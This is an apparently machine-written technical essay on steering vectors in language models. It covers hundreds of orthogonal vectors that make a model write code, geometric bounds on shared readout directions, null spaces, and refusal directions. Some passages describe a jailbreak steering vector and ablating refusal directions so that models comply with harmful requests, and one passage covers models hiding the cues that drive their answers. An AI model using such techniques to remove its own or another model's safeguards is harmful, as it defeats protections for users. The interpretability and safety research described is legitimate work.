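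This counts against one explanation of the original result, that each vector represents a different token common in code. For example, a vector might make the model produce "class" soon, and the model would then continue in Python. There could well be 800 such tokens. But a mixture of many token vectors need not represent any token, so this explanation was attractive mainly because averages of the vectors seemed to fail.

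The rescaled averages fit better with the idea that all the vectors share a component along one useful direction v. If each vector has a component c along v, the rescaled average of n vectors has a larger component, √n·c, so the average should work at least as well as any single vector.

If later layers responded only to the component along v, the plain averages should have worked too. When 20 vectors each have component c along v, their average also has component c along v, however short it is. But the average of 20 produced a refusal instead of code. So a purely linear response to one direction can't be the whole explanation. The length of a vector seems to matter in some other way.

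### Other behaviors and two hypotheses

The researcher repeated the search from three other MELBO vectors. One made the model answer as if it were an alien species, one made it pose a problem in mathematics, physics or computer science, and one was a jailbreak that made it comply with requests it would normally refuse. The KL curve for the jailbreak vector was similar to the one for the code vector, with a long stretch near zero. For the alien and science-problem vectors, few of the new vectors had a KL divergence near zero.

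Rescaled averages gave mixed results here. For the alien vector, the answers felt similar to the originals but mentioned bombs less. Averages of the science-problem vectors sometimes produced science problems and sometimes acted as jailbreaks. Averages of the jailbreak vectors sometimes produced stories instead.

The researcher offered two hypotheses and was not convinced by either. The first was that the model stores common features redundantly. Language models are thought to represent more features than they have dimensions by giving them slightly overlapping directions (this is called superposition), and overlapping features interfere with each other. A feature that has to combine with many others, such as "this is code", might then have several copies, so that the model could use whichever interferes least. If so, more common features should have more orthogonal vectors. The KL curves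 seemed consistent with this, since coding is presumably more common in the training data than pretending to be an alien. The researcher noted that the explanation came after the fact, and that 800 copies seemed far more than redundancy would require.

The second hypothesis was that the new vectors are adversarial, meaning that they exploit activations the model never has in normal use. Their large norms suggest this. The researcher disagreed, arguing that a search for adversarial vectors should find about the same number for every behavior, but the KL curves differed between behaviors. The researcher also argued that the vectors worked on more than one prompt. This second argument is weak because a vector could be unlike anything the model normally computes and still push every prompt toward the same output.

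Later the researcher read more of the answers and came to doubt the KL curves. The alien and science-problem behaviors also seemed to have about 800 working vectors, and the lengths showed where the vectors stopped working better than the KL divergence did, which was measured at only one token position on one prompt. This correction removes the main evidence for redundancy and one of the two arguments against adversarial vectors. If very different behaviors all have about 800 working vectors, the number probably depends more on the model, the two layers and the search procedure than on how the model represents any particular behavior.

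The researcher proposed a direct test of the adversarial hypothesis but did not run it. The test is to have the model write a lot of code without steering and measure how far its activations extend along each of the 800 vectors. If the model has 800 ways of representing code, its activations should extend far along many of them. If they never do for most of the vectors, the vectors are ways of triggering code from outside, not representations the model uses when it writes code unsteered.

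### What happens at layer 16

Another reader steered the model with the published vectors on a harmless prompt, "How do I feed the cat?", and compared the layer-16 activations under the first coding vector with those under each of the others. The activations were highly collinear for most of the list and less so toward the end, where the vectors also stopped producing code reliably. Randomly initialized steering vectors gave layer-16 activations with quite low cosine similarity. Most of the coding vectors therefore have nearly the same effect by layer 16, even though they are orthogonal at layer 8.

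The search selected each vector for reproducing the original vector's average layer-16 activations, so finding similar activations at that layer mostly confirms that the optimization worked. The test also shows that the match holds on a prompt unrelated to bombs. It doesn't show whether a vector found another way, such as by training on examples of code, would produce similar activations.

A linear map can also produce the convergence that the reader attributed to the nonlinearity of the layers in between. For example, the map that sends (x, y) to x + y gives the same output for (1, 0) and (0, 1). A matrix that maps 2,048 dimensions mostly onto a few will likewise give similar outputs for many orthogonal vectors.

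The later layers receive h + φ, not the steering vector alone. Suppose, for illustration, that h has length 40. If h is orthogonal to two steering vectors of length 20, which are also orthogonal to each other, then the two sums have a cosine similarity of 1600/2000 = 0.8. So activations steered by orthogonal vectors may be quite similar even at the layer where the steering happens, depending on how large the model's own activations are.

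### A better starting vector

These results come from one small model and mostly from one prompt. The search did not penalize length and, most importantly, always began with a vector that MELBO had found without supervision. Such a vector may have only a modest component along the direction that later layers use. A reader suggested starting instead with a supervised vector, such as the average activation on code minus the average on prose. If a few true directions produce the effect, a search that starts with one of them should find far fewer orthogonal vectors, just as the search in the three-dimensional example stops immediately if it starts with v. The sum of the 800 vectors should also resemble the supervised vector. The researcher did not test either prediction.

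In the closest thing to such a test, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (*Small Vectors, Big Effects*, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train steering vectors for mathematics. They added a vector, initially zero, to the residual stream at one layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, had the model attempt mathematics problems, and adjusted only the vector to make correct answers more likely. Without steering, the model averaged 14.3% on six mathematics benchmarks when its answers were sampled at temperature 1. A single vector at layer 14 raised this to 40.0%, and one at layer 15 raised it to 39.2%, compared with 43.8% for fine-tuning the whole model.

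Sinii and colleagues knew of the code experiment and wanted to find out whether orthogonal vectors could have the same effect here too. They then trained further vectors at these two layers, each orthogonal to the ones before it, up to three mutually orthogonal vectors per layer. None of the further vectors matched the original, and accuracy fell with each one.

Several differences between the experiments could explain this. The first mathematics vector was trained for what the benchmarks measure, so it probably already captured much of the most useful direction, leaving less for the later vectors. The code search started from a vector that nobody had optimized for code. The standard of success also differs. A vector that barely makes a reply look like code counts as a full success, while accuracy on hard problems drops as soon as a vector gets slightly worse. With only three vectors per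 layer, we can't tell how many more would have improved on the unsteered model, or by how much. The result does show that an orthogonal replacement is not always available, even in a space of thousands of dimensions.

The same paper has more convincing evidence of convergence than the layer-16 comparison, because the vectors had only the reward in common and nobody trained them to match each other's activations. Sinii and colleagues followed the change that each vector causes through the later layers. By layer 20, the change caused by the layer-14 vector had a cosine similarity of only 0.11 with the vector trained at layer 20. But at the model's final layer, the average changes caused by the vectors from every layer except the last had cosine similarities of at least 0.75 with each other.

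The exception, a vector at the last layer, shows how simple a steering vector's mechanism can be. It raised accuracy to 29.4%, mostly by making the model begin its answer with the word "To". Appending "To" to each prompt, without steering, produced about three quarters of the gain. Some of the code vectors may work similarly, since a model is likely to continue in Python once a reply begins with "class". The KL curve compares only next-token probabilities, so two vectors that favor the same first word would look the same even if their other effects differed.

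### Vectors found by different methods

Three papers from 2026 are relevant to the same question, though none of them searches for orthogonal vectors. Two of them compare steering vectors made for the same purpose by different methods and find that the vectors are nearly orthogonal.

Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, wanted models to be open about what influences their answers. They gave three models multiple-choice questions with a cue that pointed to a wrong option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favored it. Models often follow such cues without mentioning them in their written reasoning. To increase such mentions, they made steering vectors mainly by taking differences in means between reasoning that mentions the cue and reasoning that doesn't, and by using gradient descent to find vectors that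 make suitable sentences more likely. They scaled every vector to the same length before adding it, so differences in length can't explain the results, although they might in the code experiment.

In all three models, the optimized vectors had cosine similarities of at most 0.04 in absolute value with the difference-in-means vectors. Random directions in these models typically have similarities of around 0.02, so the two kinds of vector are practically unrelated. Nguyen and colleagues describe the vectors' effects as comparable and conclude that vectors can produce similar behavior without sharing a direction.

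However, the effects being compared are very small. The cosines come from a set of graduate-level science questions (GPQA) with the professor cue. There, the difference-in-means vector increased the share of answers that mention the cue by 6 percentage points in the largest model, Gemma-3 12B, with a margin of error of 9 points. The model began to mention the cue in 22% of cases and stopped mentioning it in 16%. Two vectors with almost no effect will always have comparable effects. On another set of questions, MMLU, the methods did have strong and similar effects, with all four versions of the vector raising the share by 24 to 28 points, but the paper does not report the cosines between those vectors.

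In one more case, where the effect was stronger, a vector built on a third set of questions, BBH, also worked on MMLU, though its cosine similarity with the MMLU vector was only 0.04. This comparison is hard to interpret because the two vectors belong to different layers, 3 and 10. In the mathematics experiment, the change caused by a layer-3 vector had a similarity of just 0.21 with the layer-10 vector by the time it reached layer 10, even though steering at either layer had a similar effect on the output. A low cosine between vectors from different layers is therefore expected and doesn't imply that they work through separate directions.

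Popp, Liu and colleagues (2026) give a second example, from writing style, in *Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer*. They used two vectors to steer Qwen3-4B to write scientific abstracts in a particular author's style. One was the average activation on the author's own abstracts minus the average on neutral abstracts that the model had written for the same papers. The other came from a separate network trained to predict a useful vector from three of the author's abstracts. The two vectors were nearly orthogonal, yet steering with either gave similar scores on a classifier that predicts who wrote a text. They conclude that at least two unrelated directions can support an author's style.

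The first kind of vector acts at layers 18 to 20 and the second at all 36, so some of the second one's effect may come from layers where the first isn't applied. The classifier also relies heavily on subject matter. It identified the right author for 31.0% of abstracts that the model had written with no information about the author, compared with 53.2% for the authors' real abstracts, so style can only account for a difference within that fairly narrow range.

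A vector can also produce a behavior indirectly, by inducing another behavior linked to it. Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Couplings*, trained models on documents about made-up characters with two unrelated traits. One character, Ducky, explains science like a playful rubber duck and discourages people from having friends. Training on the documents about Ducky had no visible effect on the models. But when the team then fine-tuned them only to explain science like a rubber duck, they also began telling users to let their friendships go. Models that had not been trained on the documents did not. Just instructing Qwen3.5-9B to talk like a rubber duck brought out the second trait in 45% of answers, and Hahm and colleagues report that activation steering can also bring out such traits.

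A search for vectors that make this model discourage friendships could therefore return one for rubber-duck talk. That vector would add one to the steering count, even though it leads to discouraging friendships only through an association learned from a set of documents. Some of the hundreds of vectors that lead to code may work in the same indirect way, and reading the outputs wouldn't reveal which ones.

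## Why one readout direction can yield hundreds of orthogonal vectors

The simplest explanation for the 800 code vectors is that later layers respond to a single readout direction d, and every vector has a small component along it, like the axes in the three-dimensional example. Soon after the experiment appeared, a reader suggested this and guessed that a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with d might be enough to make the model write code. But no more than 11 orthogonal vectors can have a cosine similarity of 0.3 with d, whether the space has 2,048 dimensions or many more.

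### How many orthogonal vectors can share a direction

Let u₁, …, uₙ be mutually orthogonal unit vectors, and let d be another unit vector. The part of d that lies in their span is (u₁·d)u₁ + … + (uₙ·d)uₙ. Because the vectors are orthogonal, its squared length is the sum of the squared coefficients, and it can't be longer than d itself. So

(u₁·d)² + … + (uₙ·d)² ≤ 1

This is Bessel's inequality. If every vector has a cosine of at least δ with d, the left side is at least nδ², which gives

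n ≤ 1/δ²

If u₁, …, uₙ are orthogonal unit vectors, then d = (u₁ + … + uₙ)/√n has a cosine of exactly 1/√n with each of them. Four orthogonal vectors can therefore each have a cosine of 0.5 with d, and a hundred can each have a cosine of 0.1.

A second reader extended the bound to vectors that are only nearly orthogonal, with cosines of at most ε between any two. A short version of the proof uses their sum, S. Since each vector has a component of at least δ along d, S has a component of at least nδ, so its length is at least nδ. Expanding its squared length gives n terms equal to 1 and n(n − 1) cross terms of at most ε:

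n²δ² ≤ ‖S‖² ≤ n + n(n − 1)ε

If ε is smaller than δ², this rearranges to

n ≤ (1 − ε)/(δ² − ε)

With δ = 0.3 and ε = 0.01, n is at most 12. If ε is larger than δ², the bound no longer applies and the number of vectors can grow exponentially with the dimension. The code search kept its vectors orthogonal up to rounding error, so this exception doesn't explain its results.

### Applying the bound to the code vectors

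The arithmetic from here to the discussion of null spaces applies the bound to the published figures and is not in the experiment's write-up. If there are 800 code vectors, the smallest cosine with d is at most 1/√800 ≈ 0.035. At length 20, that gives a component along d of at most 0.71. If 0.71 is enough to produce code, the original vector, with length 7, needed a cosine of only 0.10, which is plausible for a vector found without supervision. This would also explain why the new vectors stopped working when the researcher shortened them to length 7, since their component along d would then be only 0.25.

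More generally, suppose that a behavior requires a component of at least p along d and that vectors can have any length up to R. Each vector must then have a cosine of at least p/R with d, so the steering count is at most (R/p)². With p = 0.71, the limit is 98 vectors when R is 7 and 800 when R is 20. When R is 32, there could be one vector for each of the 2,048 dimensions. A search with the length capped at 7 would be a good test of this explanation.

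The same reasoning works if the behavior depends on several directions. Suppose a vector works whenever its projection onto some k-dimensional subspace is at least a fraction δ of its length. Summing Bessel's inequality over k orthogonal directions that span the subspace gives n ≤ k/δ², where n is the number of orthogonal vectors that work. So 800 vectors are possible with one direction and a cosine of 0.035, 8 directions and δ = 0.1, or 72 directions and δ = 0.3, and the count alone isn't enough to distinguish these cases.

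### Random vectors should sometimes work

A code vector needs a cosine of only 0.035 with d, about 1.6 times the typical size for a random vector in 2,048 dimensions (1/√2048 ≈ 0.022). Because the cosines of random vectors with d are approximately normally distributed, about 5.5% of them would exceed 0.035 with the right sign. If the single-direction explanation is right, about one random vector in twenty should therefore make the model write code when scaled to length 20. The researcher did not report testing this.

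One in twenty seems too many. The researcher later thought that the alien and science-problem behaviors also had about 800 vectors each. If a hundred unrelated behaviors each had that many, a random vector of length 20 would set off five or six of them at once. Some would presumably suppress others, but a model this easy to steer would be surprising.

Published experiments with random vectors don't show whether the prediction is correct. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) steered Llama-3.1-8B with the average difference between a fine-tuned version's activations and the original model's. This raised the rate at which the model gave in to cues in the prompt from 0.18 to 0.87, while a random vector of about the same length left it at 0.18. But the control used only one random direction, which would fail to raise the rate 19 times out of 20 even if the prediction were correct.

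*Many Are My Names* (2026) compared random directions with features from a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to split activations into interpretable parts. Between 69% and 85% of the random directions, depending on the depth in the model, had no consistent effect, compared with 21% to 26% of the features. The other 15% to 31% of random directions had a consistent effect, such as making the model bring up burdens or simplification.

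Random steering can also produce particular behaviors. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) found that adding Gaussian noise noticeably affected how often a model wrote "Wait", though a proper steering vector had a much larger effect. In *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026), random directions partly worked for the film-review task IMDb when the method adjusted their strength to the context, but they failed on three other tasks. Steering toward three further tasks with random directions lowered average accuracy over 11 tasks by 8 to 33 points. The prediction is about how often random vectors produce one chosen behavior, which none of these experiments measured.

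Testing a few hundred random vectors on the code model would be informative and take little compute. Fewer than one random vector in a hundred would work if the behavior depended on 8 directions with δ = 0.1, and almost none would work if it depended on 72 directions with δ = 0.3.

### Averages and better starting vectors

The single-direction explanation fits the rescaled averages well, since averaging and rescaling 20 vectors raises the component along d from 0.71 to about 3.2. The rescaled average of all 800 would point along d, because together they would reach the limit set by Bessel's inequality. It should then produce code at a length of only 0.71, a tenth of the original vector's length. The explanation still doesn't fit the plain averages.

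The explanation also predicts how many vectors a search would find if it started from a supervised vector. If the starting vector has cosine c with d, the squared cosines of the later vectors with d can sum to at most 1 − c², so the search can find at most 800(1 − c²) more vectors of length 20.

| Cosine of the starting vector with d | Further orthogonal vectors possible |
|---|---|
| 0.10 (the estimate for MELBO's vector) | 792 |
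| 0.50 | 600 |
| 0.90 | 152 |
| 0.99 | 15 |

Starting from a supervised direction would greatly shorten the list only if that direction were very close to d. Finding 150 more vectors after it would still be consistent with a single readout direction.

The more serious problem is that a single readout direction doesn't easily explain how the search produced these vectors. If layers 9 to 16 responded only to d, gradient descent would change a new vector only along d, apart from the parts that the search projects out. If the first new vector started near zero, it would end up pointing almost exactly along d, leaving almost no component of d for the second. To get hundreds of vectors, each would have to start as a long random vector and then gain just enough of d to match the target. The write-up doesn't specify how the search initialized them. Even if they did start as long random vectors, a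 linear response to d would not shrink the random part, yet the vectors' lengths eventually fell to zero. Unless the optimizer itself shrank them, the layers must respond to more than one direction.

### Directions that later layers ignore

If only 0.71 of a vector's 20 units of length produces the code, the rest must do little harm. Venkatesh and Kurapath explain in general terms how this is possible. Their Jacobian matrix J gives a steering vector's first-order effects on the model's output scores (logits), and adding a component of any size from the null space of J doesn't change those effects. The dimension of the null space is the dimension of the residual stream minus the rank of J.

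This does not mean that every steering vector has an orthogonal replacement. Split v into a part r that is orthogonal to the null space and a part m inside it. Any vector with the same first-order effect has the form v′ = r + m′, where m′ is also in the null space, and

v·v′ = ‖r‖² + m·m′

This is zero only if m·m′ = −‖r‖², which is impossible when m is zero. A steering vector therefore has an orthogonal replacement with the same first-order effect if and only if it has an ignored part. A search that starts from an imprecise vector can find such a replacement.

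The number of orthogonal vectors with the same effect also sets a minimum size for the null space. If n orthogonal vectors all have the same first-order effect, subtracting the first from each of the others gives n − 1 linearly independent vectors that have no first-order effect. So 800 code vectors with identical linear effects would require at least 799 dimensions that the layers in between ignore. (This result and the condition for orthogonal replacements are not in Venkatesh and Kurapath's paper.) The match in the code experiment was approximate and the vectors were long, so 799 is a rough guide. But we may well learn more from the 800 vectors about how much those layers ignore than about how the model represents code.

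Direct measurements of Jacobians suggest that models do respond weakly to most directions. Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, computed exact Jacobians for three models on 1,000 samples of Wikipedia text. They multiplied the Jacobians of successive layers and calculated the effective rank of the product. Like the participation ratio, effective rank equals k when k singular values are equal and the rest are zero. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 4,096 dimensions, it was about 436 for the last layer alone but only 6.7 for all 32 layers together. In OLMo 3 7B, the effective rank for all layers was about 326 before training and 42 after, so the model mostly learned this insensitivity.

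Even when the effective rank is low, the model may still respond weakly to the other directions. The measure squares the singular values, so a direction with a tenth of the strongest one's effect counts for a hundredth as much. *FishBack* (2026) gives a structural reason why exact null directions are rare. Layer normalization, which rescales activations before each block reads them, erases two directions, but these survive because the residual stream also carries the activations past the block unchanged. Later layers may therefore respond to a vector of length 20 in a direction where a vector of length 1 has no visible effect.

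The ignored directions may also differ from prompt to prompt. To work on every prompt, the extra part of a steering vector has to lie in or near the null space for each one. *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (Sarkar and Deka, 2026) estimates the effective rank of JᵀJ averaged over many texts. For a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, the estimate is about 1,990 of 2,304 dimensions, which would leave few directions that the model always ignores. But it comes from a curve fitted to four counts of sparse-autoencoder features, not from calculating the Jacobian, and one of the paper's 95% intervals runs from 545 to 5,130, with an upper end more than twice the number of dimensions. The estimate is too uncertain to rule out a large shared null space, but it is a good reason not to infer one from measurements on single prompts.

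### What Venkatesh and Kurapath's tests show

In the main experiment, adding a random orthogonal vector to v barely changed the scores for five traits in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. But the sum still contained v, so the test doesn't show that the orthogonal vector could produce the trait alone. The added vector also had a length of only 1, so if v is much longer, as differences between activations often are, the addition hardly changes it.

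A follow-up with 50 random directions per trait gave less clear results. The average shift exceeded the paper's threshold of 0.2 standard deviations in three of the ten combinations of trait and model: sentiment in Qwen (0.29) and Llama (0.27), and politeness in Llama (0.24). In another test, which also varied the topic and genre of the prompts, the shifts for truthfulness and agreeableness reached about 0.7 even on ordinary prompts. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute this to noisy trait classifiers. They may be right, but noise this large would also make it hard to establish that two vectors are equivalent.

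To estimate the size of the null space, they collected activations on 200 prompts, computed their covariance matrix and counted the singular values above 0.01. They found 57 to 63 in Llama, depending on the layer, and 116 to 139 in Qwen, and treated all the remaining dimensions as ignored. However, 200 activations can vary around their mean in at most 199 dimensions. The method would have classed at least 95% of Llama's 4,096 dimensions and 90% of Qwen's 2,048 as ignored, whatever the models did with them. (The paper gives null-space fractions of about 94% and 86%, but its formula gives 98.6% and 93.2% for the same ranks.)

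Covariance also measures how those 200 prompts vary rather than how the model responds, so it could miss a direction the model responds to strongly if the prompts happen not to differ along it. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they did not check whether the two spaces coincide. The exact Jacobians support their theory better than their own estimate does.

They also compared logits directly, this time using orthogonal vectors of the same length as v. They divided the change from adding an orthogonal vector to v by the change from replacing v with a random vector. The ratio was below 1 for every trait, which they took as evidence that orthogonal additions are less disruptive.

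From vector lengths alone, we would expect a ratio below 1. If v has length L, adding an orthogonal vector of the same length moves the activation by L. Replacing v with a random vector of length L, which is almost orthogonal to v, moves the activation by about √2·L, because it removes one vector and adds another. A model that responded equally to every direction would therefore give a ratio of about 1/√2 ≈ 0.71, which matches the average for Qwen.

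Llama's average was lower, at 0.59, because v affected its logits more than a random vector did. For formality, v moved the logits by 119 and the orthogonal vector moved them by 64. If these effects are at right angles, replacing one vector with the other should move the logits by √(119² + 64²) ≈ 135, close to the measured 137. Orthogonal vectors therefore still affect Llama's logits, despite the lower ratio.

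Across the five traits, adding the orthogonal vector changed the logits 85% to 105% as much as adding v did in Qwen, and 54% to 84% as much in Llama, so these vectors are not even approximately in the null space of the logits. Yet they had little effect on the trait scores when tested at length 1, and Venkatesh and Kurapath expect the same of longer ones. They compare v to a steady wind and the orthogonal vector to turbulence, which may be just as strong but doesn't push in a consistent direction.

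This comparison supports a weaker claim than the null-space theorem, but one more relevant to counting directions. For a count of steering vectors, the extra component only has to leave the *behavior* unchanged. For example, a vector can change many of the model's word choices without making it more polite. The code vectors fit this description, since some led to malformed Python and at least one to JavaScript.

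### When the orthogonal part matters

All of these arguments rely on first-order approximations, which can fail for changes of realistic size. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested one such approximation on Qwen3-32B in *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*. They rewrote multiple-choice questions in ways meant to preserve the task and tried to predict when a correct answer would become wrong. At a middle layer, they calculated the gradient of the correct answer's lead over each alternative and took its dot product with the change in activations. According to this linear estimate, almost none of the answers should have changed, but 193 of 2,394 did.

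The estimate, which relied on a gradient at the middle of the model, also ranked the cases poorly. Its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random failure above a random success, was 0.683, compared with 0.869 for the correct answer's lead before the rewrite. This may be partly because the estimate used only the last token's activation, while a rewrite also changes the activations of other tokens.

Nonlinearity could also explain why the plain averages of code vectors failed even though they keep the shared component. One untested possibility is that the long orthogonal part weakens the model's tendency to refuse the bomb prompt, and the shared component then makes it answer in code. Layer normalization could cause the weakening, because a long added vector makes the original activation a smaller share of the next block's input.

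Braun's (2025) master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, gives further reason to think that the orthogonal part matters. Braun made steering vectors for 36 behaviors of Llama 2-7B-Chat from seven kinds of prompt. Vectors for the same behavior had cosines between 0.07 and 0.86, depending on the kinds of prompt used, but worked about equally well on average. However, one shared direction could easily account for this, because two vectors with a cosine of 0.07 can each have a cosine of up to 0.73 with the same d. The same geometry limits larger sets severely.

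On individual questions, however, correlations between the vectors' effects were mixed, and some were negative, even though behaviors that were easy to steer with one kind of vector were usually easy to steer with the others. With a single linear readout, two vectors with the same component along d should have the same effect on every question. So either the relevant direction changes from question to question, or the parts that the vectors don't share also affect the result.

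Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, propose a theory in which both are true. Because of superposition, the difference between an activation that expresses a concept and one that doesn't contains overlapping contributions from many concepts. For each prompt, this difference defines a central axis. The contributions at right angles to the axis cancel out, and Gao and colleagues summarize them with a plane called the normal plane.

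An ideal steering vector would lie along the axis, but a real one, averaged over many prompts, also has a component in the plane. In some sectors of the plane, this component strengthens the target concept and makes it appear sooner, while in others it strengthens competing concepts and delays or suppresses the target. The favorable sectors differ between prompts, and Gao and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the axis and steering vector don't contain enough information to locate the favorable ones.

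They tested the theory on 100 concepts with Gemma-2B-IT and LLaMA2-7B-Chat. For each prompt, they split the steering vector into a part along the axis and a part orthogonal to it, then shrank the orthogonal part in 25 steps, from full size to zero. At each step, they tried 25 steering strengths. With a larger orthogonal part, the concept appeared at lower strengths, but the output also became incoherent at lower strengths. As strength increased, the output stayed coherent longest when the orthogonal part was zero.

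Both the failed plain averages and the malformed classes in the code experiment fit these findings.

However, the experiment doesn't show that directions orthogonal to the *readout* matter. Gao and colleagues measured orthogonality relative to the difference between two activations for a particular prompt, and that difference may point well away from the direction that later layers read. If so, what they call the orthogonal component contains part of the readout direction, and shrinking that component would weaken the concept even if the model read it from one fixed direction. Shrinking the component also shortens the steering vector, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of direction from that of length.

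The evidence that favorable sectors are unpredictable is also indirect. Gao and colleagues found no meaningful correlation (−0.034) between the similarity of two prompts' axes and the similarity of the steering strengths at which the concept appeared. Unpredictable sectors would produce this result, but so would a noisy measure of those strengths. In a separate experiment, they optimized steering vectors for individual prompts and mapped how well different directions around the axis worked. In the example they describe in detail, moving along the axis steadily promoted the concept in the best sector and suppressed it in the worst. This is stronger evidence that orthogonal components can matter, but the map covers only the two orthogonal directions along which the optimized vectors varied most. Most of the hundreds of other directions could still have no effect on the concept.

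## Refusal directions and the test for independence under intervention

Nobody tested whether the 800 code vectors act separately or all feed into the same later step. Such a test exists for refusal, the behavior whose directions researchers have studied most. Arditi and colleagues claimed in 2024 that a single direction mediates refusal. They found a difference-in-means direction in each of 13 open chat models of up to 72 billion parameters. Ablating it largely stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. They called this an existence proof and noted that the direction might represent harm or danger rather than refusal itself. A removal dimension of one does not determine how many other directions would work just as well.

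### Gradient search and concept cones

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, used gradient descent to search for other refusal directions. They started with a random vector and adjusted it while keeping the model's weights fixed. The loss favors vectors that make the model refuse when added and comply when ablated. It also penalizes any change that ablation causes in answers to harmless requests. Ablating the directions found this way lowered scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, about 40% less on average than ablating the difference-in-means directions. The difference-in-means direction therefore seems to contain something besides refusal.

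They then looked for whole regions of such directions, which they call concept cones. Given orthonormal vectors b₁, …, bₙ, the cone is the set of all combinations

λ₁b₁ + … + λₙbₙ

in which no coefficient is negative and at least one is positive. Every direction in the cone has to control refusal. Negative coefficients are out because −b₁ would push against refusal. During the search, Wollschläger and colleagues computed the loss both for the basis vectors and for random directions between them, and restored orthogonality after every step.

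To test a cone, they drew 256 directions from it at random and measured how well ablating each one worked on a standard set of harmful requests. They found cones of up to five dimensions in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. As the dimension grew, however, more of the sampled directions worked poorly, and in Gemma 2 2B the decline was steep at the fifth dimension. The dimension of a cone therefore depends on how many weak directions one accepts.

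Within the Qwen2.5 family, performance fell faster in the smaller models as dimension increased. Wollschläger and colleagues suggest that a wider residual stream (5,120 dimensions in the 14B model and 1,536 in the 1.5B model) has room for more distinct directions. But five orthogonal vectors fit easily into 1,536 dimensions, so width alone can't explain the difference.

A five-dimensional cone is also compatible with a single readout direction d, at least for vector addition. Five orthogonal vectors can each have a cosine of 1/√5 ≈ 0.45 with d, and every other direction in their cone then has a higher cosine with d. The basis vectors would be the weakest directions in the cone, and the paper notes that they tend to fail first.

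There is some evidence that the directions aren't interchangeable. For Gemma 2 2B, the team sampled a few directions from a four-dimensional cone and kept the one that worked best on each request. This beat sampling the same number of answers with a single direction ablated, but the advantage disappeared with more samples. Different directions may therefore matter for different requests.

### Orthogonal directions can depend on each other

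Orthogonal directions do not necessarily have independent effects on a model. If r and v are orthogonal, ablating v from an activation h leaves h·r unchanged in that activation. But the next layer computes its output from the edited activation, so the component of that output along r may change.

For example, suppose h·v = 4 and the next layer adds half of that along r. Normally, the component along r grows by 2. With v ablated, it doesn't grow, even though r and v are orthogonal and the layer is linear.

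Wollschläger and colleagues found that this happens in practice. They used the gradient search to find a refusal direction orthogonal to the difference-in-means direction in Gemma 2 2B. They ran the model on 128 harmful instructions and, at each layer, measured the cosine between the last token's activation and each direction, with and without ablating the other. Ablating either direction weakened the other in later layers. They found similar interactions in other models.

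Ablating r and ablating v can therefore both stop refusal through the same mechanism. If ablating r keeps later layers from writing v, refusal may stop only because v is missing. This can happen even when r and v are exactly orthogonal.

### Representational independence

The stricter criterion that Wollschläger and colleagues propose is representational independence. Let x be the activation at some layer in a normal run, x′ the activation there when v is ablated at every layer, and x″ the activation when r is ablated instead. The two directions are representationally independent over a set of layers if, at each of those layers,

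cos(x′, r) = cos(x, r) and cos(x″, v) = cos(x, v)

Two directions are independent under intervention if ablating one doesn't change how strongly the activations express the other, either directly or through what the layers in between compute.

Exact equality is nearly impossible for orthogonal directions, because ablation also shortens the activation. If x has a cosine of 0.3 with v, ablating v immediately raises the cosine with an orthogonal r by about 5%. In practice independence is a matter of degree, and the search minimizes the average over layers of

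(cos(x, r) − cos(x′, r))² + (cos(x, v) − cos(x″, v))²

This term is added to the loss from the original gradient search, so that a new direction has to be independent and also control refusal. The average leaves out the last tenth of the layers, since a constraint so close to the output would restrict what the model can write. This exemption matters for counting because two directions that both control refusal have to affect the same output eventually, so they can be independent only up to some depth.

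The team started from the difference-in-means direction and searched for new directions, each independent of it and of all those already found. Results varied a lot between runs, so they trained five candidates per round and kept the best. After five rounds they had five further directions, and ablating these worked clearly better than ablating random vectors. They had fixed the number of rounds in advance, so the models may have more such directions.

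The later directions worked less well than the earlier ones. Even the first succeeded only about 36% of the time in one test, while the difference-in-means direction succeeded 53% to 80%, depending on the model. The decline could mean that the number of such directions is limited, or just that each additional constraint makes the optimization harder.

Ablating the independent directions together worked better. In Gemma 2 2B, the success rate rose with each direction added, exceeded that of the difference-in-means direction once four were ablated, and then leveled off. Ablating several difference-in-means directions from different layers did not produce a similar gain. Wollschläger and colleagues conclude that several distinct mechanisms drive refusal. They acknowledge that they optimized every direction toward the same target responses, which may have kept the search from finding fully distinct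 mechanisms.

### Steering as a single control

Later steering experiments make refusal look much simpler. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computed separate difference-in-means directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of requests that were harmful, incomplete, beyond the model's abilities, or addressed to it as if it were human. In Gemma-2-9B-IT, the directions typically had cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 with each other, and a few pairs were nearly orthogonal. Sampling noise doesn't explain these differences, because directions computed from different examples of the same kind had cosines above 0.95.

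Yet steering with any of the 11 directions gave nearly the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and over-refusal (refusing harmless ones). At the strengths in the paper's main results, Gemma refused at least 92% of both kinds with every direction. That figure is weak evidence on its own, because any vector strong enough to make a model refuse everything would produce it. The weaker settings are more informative, and there too refusal and over-refusal rose together, though somewhat more gradually for four of the directions not based on safety. The direction from incomplete requests hardly changed either rate in Qwen-7B-Chat.

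The directions differed more in the style of refusal. In Gemma, the direction from requests that treat the model as human made every refusal cite the model's own limitations, and the one from incomplete requests mostly made the model say it didn't understand. Most of the safety directions made it cite harm or illegality. The pattern was weaker in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. All these answers count equally toward the refusal rate, so an experiment that measures only the rate will miss any dimension that affects style.

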